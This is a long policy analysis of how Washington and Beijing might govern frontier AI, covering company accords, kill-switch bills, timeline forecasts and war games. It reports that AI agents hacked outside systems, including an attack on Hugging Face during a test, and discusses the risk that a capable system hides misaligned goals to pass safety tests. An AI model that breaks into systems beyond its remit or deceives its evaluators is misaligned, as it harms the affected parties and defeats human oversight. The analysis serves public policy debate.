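Washington has shown that it can stop a model, but not predictably. In June the government told Anthropic not to provide Mythos to foreigners, and Anthropic withdrew it from everybody. Mallaby points out that OpenAI had a similarly powerful hacking model and received no such order. He wants a federal authority that must test every frontier model before release, much as other agencies approve aircraft and medicines. No such authority exists. In August the White House met the big developers to settle how it would treat frontier models, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. Because the rules are private, Beijing can't judge whether Washington is following them.

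On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), it has 120 days, until about 1 February, to recommend what the government should do about AI, and it will examine how companies report breaches. That could supply the American half of the incident channel. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Bessent among its members, which would connect it to the talks with China. But Trump's announcement gave it no stated authority, and Clayton seems to prioritize speed. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

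The AI Kill Switch Act would fill part of the gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that brought in at least $500 million in the previous year. However, it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents were using an unreleased model when they attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the bill might not have applied to that breach, which preceded it.

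Chinese law has a similar gap. Rules from 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public, but they exempt models not offered to the public. Still, Chinese companies have little room to refuse their government. In 2026, for example, Beijing blocked Meta's roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders. So Beijing could probably carry out a promise faster than Washington. It could also break one more quietly, because no independent court, legislature or newspaper would be likely to expose the breach.

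Neither country's armed forces have published a rule adopting the pledge to keep humans involved in major military action. The Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, seven weeks before Bessent described the pledge. Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill in June to preserve human accountability in American weapons systems, but Congress hasn't passed it. Such a law would give Beijing better evidence of American commitment than a television interview, but it would not bind China's military.

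### What the White House Accord can bind

The accord of 29 September is Washington's main answer to the summer's break-ins. Executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed its single page with Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

- Each company monitors what its models can do, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
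- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the results and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Trump calls the accord "morally binding". A company that ignored it would embarrass itself, and one that advertised audits it never held might face legal action for deceiving its customers. But the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. It names no government auditor or single method of testing, so the companies choose their own auditors and work out the standards together. The accord also doesn't bind anyone who didn't sign, including Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer. So Trump couldn't use it to guarantee to Xi that American companies would observe a limit.

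OpenAI, one of the signatories, argues for going further in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*. It says the federal government has things no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence, expertise on biological and nuclear weapons, and secure places to run tests. Private auditors lack these too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replies that the duties OpenAI lists must be carried out in order because they have "unstated prerequisites". For example, Congress could require audits tomorrow, but they would mean little until somebody had settled what an auditor should measure.

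The accord does mention possible future laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies already "accepting responsibility". The FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most powerful models, may be the best way to turn the accord into law. According to Lau and colleagues, its Democratic sponsor wants to add audits of recursive self-improvement, the kind of development an agreement with China would most need to cover. Her Republican co-sponsor hasn't accepted the changes, and Congress can't override a veto without Republican votes.

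### Companies that ask for a speed limit

AI companies warn about the risks of their own products but keep building them. In plans for selling shares that leaked in late September, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The New York Times reported the same week that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

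More than 1,100 people who build AI models, from several laboratories, signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asks governments to help the industry slow down. (Amodei's essay has a similar title but is a separate document.) They reason that if one company slows alone, its rivals take its customers and researchers, and AI arrives just as fast. Mallaby says that progress would continue even if Google closed its AI business tomorrow. A rule that applied to every developer from the same date would remove the disadvantage of slowing down.

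The letter is unusually good evidence, because its signatories would probably lose money if governments did what they ask. But it doesn't commit their employers, and signing is much easier than delaying a product launch. Large companies might also shape the rule to suit themselves, for instance by supporting audits that OpenAI could easily afford but that would ruin a small competitor. An American rule would also leave Chinese developers free to catch up, although ChinaTalk expects them to slow down too, without American advances to copy. Chinese companies compete on price in a crowded market, so they have just as much reason to want their own government to restrain everyone or no one.

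### Other countries and open-weight models

An agreement between the two leading countries would still leave dangerous models in many other hands. Mallaby's "AI trilemma" is that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, but these goals conflict. For example, compulsory tests would reassure voters but slow companies down, while racing ahead would help against China but frighten voters. He thinks officials are so absorbed by staying ahead of China that they have "zero to say" about proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI to criminals, terrorists and hostile states.

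Some months before Mallaby spoke, hackers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to steal data in an attack in Mexico. When the companies found out, they ended the attack by cutting off access. Nobody could have cut off access to an open-weight model running on the hackers' own computers. Mallaby assumes that China will match Mythos within 8 to 15 months and, if it continues its present practice, publish the weights. He says a Chinese industry leader agreed with him that an "open-weight nuclear weapon" is a bad idea.

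His remedy is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons could have civilian nuclear technology if they accepted inspections and didn't build bombs. In the AI version, a country that set up a responsible safety institute would get access to advanced models and its own "kill switch" to shut them off. That would address Europeans' reasonable fear of losing access to American AI, which a president could now arbitrarily cut off even if, say, a chemical company relied on it.

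The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has limits. Inspectors can track uranium, but anyone can copy a model's weights in hours. India, Israel and Pakistan also never joined the treaty, and all three built bombs. France's Mistral and some American companies publish open-weight models too, but the strongest are mostly Chinese at present, so a deal between Washington and Beijing to hold back the most dangerous ones would cover much of the immediate risk. Singer argues that some protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, only work if every country adopts them.

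Other countries also control part of the supply chain, which gives them some influence. The Netherlands reluctantly joined American controls on chipmaking machines. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the United States and its partners promise one another reliable supplies for AI. Labenz worries that about 35 countries are being asked to choose a side under this initiative, while China is building an international AI organisation of its own. A safety agreement will be harder to extend to the rest of the world once countries have joined rival blocs. Giving these countries a voice early would help, but each extra member slows agreement.

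### Outlasting Trump and Xi

The present dialogue owes much to the good relationship between Trump and Xi. Trump received Xi in Washington with what CBS News called "unusual warmth". But friendly relations did not prevent a trade war in Trump's first term, which he began within months of Xi giving him a banquet in the Forbidden City in November 2017. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Xi, who is 73, has named no successor.

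The legal form of a promise affects how easily a new leader can drop it.

| Form | What the United States needs to make it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding between leaders | A conversation | Either leader changes his mind |
| Executive agreement | The president's signature | A later president withdraws |
| Law on American companies | Both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and the president | Congress repeals it |
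| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, a president can withdraw |

A domestic law is the hardest of these to undo, partly because companies will have spent money complying with it. But it binds only one country, and a Chinese law gives less assurance because the Party can change it at will. A treaty is weaker than it sounds, since a president may leave it without asking the Senate, as Trump did with a nuclear missile treaty in 2019.

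Analysts told CBS News after the September summit that its main value was in new working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Officials who meet every month learn whom to call and can keep working while their leaders quarrel. But either government can still cancel the meetings, as Beijing did with arms control talks in 2024.

A fixed term might help, because a new leader would have to renew the agreement or openly let it end. New START was two days from expiry when the United States and Russia extended it in February 2021, two weeks after Biden took office. The treaty allowed only one extension, of five years, and nothing replaced it when that extension ran out in 2026. An AI agreement could allow repeated renewals and require talks on a successor to begin at least a year before each deadline.

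## Why the best arrangement is still unsettled

An agreement that two governments keep for decades is useful only if it is the right one, and nobody has shown which one that is. People who want peace and safe AI variously recommend a larger American lead, a shared limit on the speed of development, an indefinite halt, or just guardrails and a warning line. Katzke and Futerman reduce the American decision to a choice between a project led by the United States and joint control that includes China. Money and national loyalty explain some of the disagreement, but sincere and well-informed people would still disagree because the answer depends on facts nobody knows yet.

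### When superintelligence might arrive

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human team and no AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with a strong forecasting record ("superforecasters"), published a very different estimate in June. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century.

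The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its 2025 scenario had superintelligence arriving in 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that at the end of 2025 the project's new model gave 2034. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for automated coding more than a year earlier. He defines automated coding as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

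| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project's model | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coding | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AGI | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 |
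| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

The two organisations are forecasting different things. The institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could take over AI research long before that, so both forecasts could in principle come true. But the AI Futures Project expects automated research to set off an intelligence explosion, which would leave little time between the automation of AI research and AGI.

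The 2050 estimate is also conditional. The institute's experts put the chance that AGI will exist before 2100 at 80%, and 2050 is their median date if it does. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and a greater chance that it will come later or never. The figure is approximate because medians of separate questions don't multiply exactly. The experts answered in the spring, before much of the evidence behind the November forecast existed.

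That evidence is thin too. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, but would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, at the low end of METR's range AI is speeding up progress by about a quarter, and at the high end it is more than doubling the pace. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the conclusion.

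Forecasters can also reach very different dates from the same data. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that their older method extended the trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. Nobody knew what length would amount to automated coding, and people disagreed about whether the trend would steepen. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work $u$ times as fast with AI, the method takes the gain over normal speed, $u-1$, and assumes that it keeps doubling every $d$ months. The speed-up $U$ that automated coding requires then arrives after

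$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

months. Suppose that $U$ is 10 and the gain doubles every six months. If AI makes programmers 1.3 times as fast today, automated coding is 29 months away. If it makes them three times as fast, it is 13 months away. These inputs are invented, but METR's range for Anthropic's overall progress is just as wide.

### Control, leads and intentions

Even if people knew when superintelligence would arrive, they wouldn't know how hard it would be to control. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. His main reason is that a clever system with the wrong goals might realise they were wrong and hide them until it no longer had to. If he is right, a safe system and a deceptive one could get the same test results. The summer's break-ins don't settle how hard control will be, because someone who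 expects it to be easy can see them as faults that engineers will learn to fix.

It is equally uncertain whether a few months' lead would be decisive. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because its government might fail to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Ryan Hass likewise expects the two countries to develop AI side by side, with neither gaining a decisive edge. Rendall and colleagues think one country might gain such an edge, and warn that this could replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy. If adoption is as slow as Mallaby expects, CNAS and Hass are probably right, but AI that could organise its own adoption might spread much faster.

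It is also unclear what each government would do with a lead. CNAS interprets Chinese policy in four ways and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture. AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities, but it is less central to Chinese AI than it is in Silicon Valley and might remain so. American intentions are no clearer. Colin Kahl told Chivvis that Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, wants to contain China's communist government until it collapses, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. Kahl considers this infeasible and probably reckless, and wants the United States to protect its own interests without trying to change China. A Chinese official can't know whether the president who gets superintelligence will be closer to Pottinger's view or Kahl's.

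### How the answer changes with the facts

Suppose that superintelligence is ten years away, and that researchers can learn to control it but need most of that time. Suppose also that a few months' lead gives no lasting advantage, that inspectors could catch a large secret project before it succeeded, and that both countries want superintelligence eventually but neither plans to use it to subdue the other. The best course is then probably to keep competing under guardrails while preparing ways to verify compliance with a stricter limit later. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

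| Changed assumption | Arrangement it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is a year or two away | An immediate halt to large training runs | Inspectors can check that chips are off, and better methods would come too late |
| It is at least 30 years away | Guardrails and an incident channel only | Limits designed today would be obsolete by then |
| It is easy to control | Competition, with rules that spread access widely | The main remaining danger is who holds the power |
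| Expert-level AI can't help people learn to control it | An indefinite halt, as in the MIRI draft | Plan A depends on AI systems doing most of the research |
| A few months' lead is decisive | A verified limit that keeps the two countries level | Each would otherwise have a strong reason to dash or to sabotage |
| Inspectors would find a secret project too late | Resilience, and a lead for whoever can keep one | A limit would reward the government that broke it |
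| China doesn't want superintelligence | American rules first, then an invitation to match them | The United States could slow down without handing over its lead |
| One government would use superintelligence to subdue the other | Deterrence, including the threat of sabotage | The threatened government would not trust promises |

Several entries are debatable. If a small lead is decisive, for instance, a verified limit is best for the two countries together, but an American government confident of winning might prefer to keep its lead. It is harder still to choose when more than one assumption changes. Superintelligence being a year or two away favours a halt, but a halt is dangerous if inspectors would also be too slow. No proposal deals well with this combination, which is what someone expects if they accept the November forecast and doubt that verification can be ready in time.

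### What each kind of evidence can show

Historical cases prove that something is possible, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is. Nuclear arms control shows that bitter rivals can accept limits. Kokotajlo points out two ways nuclear weapons differ from AI. A nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to turn on its owner, and a president can't easily use one to become a dictator at home. Both differences should make leaders more eager for an AI agreement than they were for nuclear ones, but nuclear history can't show how much more.

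A more recent case involves AI itself. R. David Edelman writes in the Brookings collection that about five years earlier, serious defence officials in both countries were nearly certain that the other was putting AI in or near control of its nuclear weapons. Unofficial talks and quiet diplomacy helped produce the 2024 declaration on human control. This was a success between the United States and China, but it is a single case, and neither country had to give up anything it wanted.

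War games let researchers watch people make decisions under pressure. Rich Girven of RAND reports that its researchers have run 52 two-hour sessions on AGI crises, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six of them. The players advised the US president, and a simulated national security adviser led the discussion. They first learned from American intelligence that China had begun a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have already achieved AGI and asked for government support.

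Players who cared most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those more worried about unsafe AI were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players also favoured a more aggressive response if they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. So people with the same briefing disagreed in the ways the table above shows. The game is good evidence of why advisers disagree, but it can't show which were right.

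The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes another RAND game, also played in six sessions. In it, a Chinese AI system repairs software flaws so quickly that American spies begin to lose their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit Taiwan, as well as American banks, factories and telephone companies. The players couldn't establish whether the Chinese government, a runaway AI system or somebody else was responsible. Many still wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or use their remaining access before they lost it. This supports the premise of mutual assured AI malfunction and suggests that a threatened government might act without knowing who is responsible. But all the players had American roles, none faced real consequences, and RAND had written the scenario.

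*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of two House committees, from both parties, played the US side in a Taiwan crisis set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and needed three more than its opponent to win a target. The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. When the Americans strengthened some defences, it moved on to the software and data they had left exposed. The exercise was useful for finding weak points in American defences, but it tested only attack and defence, so it did not show whether Beijing would rather negotiate.

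Simulations can also depend heavily on their instructions. In *GPS-Bench* (2026), AI agents played 13 governments, companies and other parties to the dispute over American chip controls. When the agents could choose their partners freely, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members. When the researchers required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. The agents then agreed to allow free trade in a verified category of weaker chips and to exchange compute for safety measures, but they excluded the most advanced chips. This is a useful list of possible deals, but the mixed coalitions formed only after the researchers added a single instruction.

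Results from a single game deserve particular caution. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, Nathan Labenz describes playing in a game, partly organised by Kokotajlo, in which the United States and China went to war although the AI systems were fairly benign. That outcome is a reason to plan for war without a rogue AI, but it doesn't show how likely such a war is. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces a game about when a country might attack its rival's AI industry, and offers only initial observations and hypotheses.

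The detail in a scenario such as Plan A lets critics test whether its steps fit together, but it also makes the whole story unlikely. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of going as described, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent. That is a fair warning against treating a story as a forecast, but it overlooks the value of specific detail, which let critics find many weaknesses in Plan A.

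Formal models are much simpler, so they show which assumptions determine the result. In Gan's model, for example, cheaper monitoring extends cooperation by about a year. But a model can't supply the true cost of monitoring, and a government that doubts the inputs has no reason to accept the result.

Expert surveys show how widely opinion varies, and researchers can later check the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark performance suggests its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a few years, so their record is little help in judging their estimate of 2047. The September poll on the speed of AI is evidence that American voters might support a limit, but not that the limit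 would work.

### Disagreements about what matters

Two people could agree on every forecast and still recommend opposite policies. Suppose both think that restraint brings a 5% chance of human extinction and a 20% chance that the rival country ends up dominating the world. Racing brings a 15% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of domination. Count extinction as a loss of 1, domination by the rival as a loss of $d$, and the benefits lost through delay as $c$. Restraint is the better policy if

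$$0.05 + 0.20d + c < 0.15 + 0.05d, \quad\text{or}\quad 0.15d + c < 0.10.$$

If delay does no harm, a person should choose restraint unless they think domination is at least two-thirds as bad as extinction. If delay is as bad as a 5% chance of extinction ($c=0.05$), the threshold falls to one-third. Someone who thinks domination is half as bad as extinction would therefore support restraint in the first case and racing in the second.

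No experiment can measure $d$ or $c$. Extinction looks far worse to someone who counts all the people who would never be born than to someone who counts only those alive now, and domination looks worse to someone who expects it to be permanent. *Against racing to AGI* reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. If Chinese officials fear American domination as much, the formula implies that both governments should race.

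Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI is as useful as its supporters hope. According to Labenz, Amodei thinks AI could produce about a century of medical progress in five to ten years. A patient with an incurable disease and a parent of young children could reasonably disagree about whether to wait. Better research could reduce the uncertainty about the percentages, but people would still have to decide through politics how much weight to give each outcome. Most of the people affected by a decision by Washington and Beijing have no vote in either country.

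### Why the question keeps changing

An arrangement can go out of date while officials are still negotiating it. CNAS divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close, one has it, and both have it. Each phase calls for different choices, but AGI may arrive so gradually that officials can't tell which phase they are in. Measurements of the gap between the two countries also go out of date quickly. Hass cited figures in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9.3% to 1.7%, and called this "the new normal". Bloomberg Intelligence's measure, from a different test, also fell steeply during 2026. A treaty that relied on either measure would have needed revision within a year.

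Published recommendations also change the negotiation they are meant to guide. CNAS advises Washington to open diplomatic channels with China on AI, but in the same list it recommends preparing to steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and holding an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing it. This combination makes sense for an American planner who expects talks to fail, but Chinese officials can also read the report, and it gives them a reason to hide their progress from American diplomats. Similarly, if an American publishes the terms Washington should accept, Beijing can treat them as the opening offer.

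Forecasts can have the same effect. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. If it persuades both governments to slow down, it will turn out wrong because they heeded its warning. But it could instead convince them that a decisive advantage is a year away and set off the race it warns about.

### Steps that help in most futures

A common reply is that governments can act before settling these questions by choosing measures that would help under most assumptions and keep other options open. Frelinger and Mueller take this approach in the AGI Rideout strategy.

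The strongest evidence for this approach is that different crises expose the same shortages of information. In Predd and colleagues' game, the players wanted the government to understand frontier AI better, at home and abroad. In the cyber game, they lacked reliable information about both Chinese and American models. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China used online influence campaigns and then physical attacks to exploit Americans' distrust of AI. Those players also struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. The recommendations include closer government monitoring of frontier AI and faster ways to identify an attacker. RAND designed all three games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same finding from independent teams would be.

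Better incident reports, outside testing, chip records and stronger cyber defences would be useful under nearly every set of assumptions in the table. Some also take a long time to prepare. If reliable checks on data centres need five years of work, governments that start in 2027 will have them in 2032, while those that wait until 2029 to be sure they want a limit won't have them until 2034. Starting early therefore makes sense even for someone who thinks a limit will probably never be necessary.

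But small steps may be too slow. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a five-year programme will finish about four years too late. Edelman recommends repeating the method that led to the declaration on nuclear weapons, in which unofficial experts clear up misunderstandings before governments make commitments. That method is good only if the two countries have enough time to use it.

Counting the futures in which a measure helps can also mislead, because the measure may help very little in the ones that matter most. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures. Small steps cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point in each, for an average of one point. A halt cuts it by 30 points in the two futures where superintelligence is both close and hard to control, and does nothing in the other eight, for an average of six points. The halt reduces the average risk six times as much,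 even though small steps help in five times as many futures. It may still be the wrong choice if its drawbacks in the other eight are large enough, so the decision also depends on values.

Small steps, such as joint tests, can also reassure people falsely. If Kokotajlo is right that a capable system might hide its goals, a model could pass every test the two governments had agreed on and still be dangerous. Officials who had spent a year negotiating those tests would find it hard to tell their leaders that passing them didn't show a model was safe.

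Governments could reduce both dangers by deciding in advance what evidence would make them move from small steps to limits. They might agree to stop large training runs for three months if independent evaluators in both countries found that AI had tripled the speed of AI research at any company. They would have to settle who measures this and give the evaluators access, and a company could try to stay just below the threshold. But Predd and colleagues report that the more aggressive responses their players wanted would have meant bypassing normal government procedures, which is a good reason to decide before a crisis. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive could also accept such a rule. Someone who expects it in 2050 would give up little by agreeing now, because they would expect the rule to go unused for many years.
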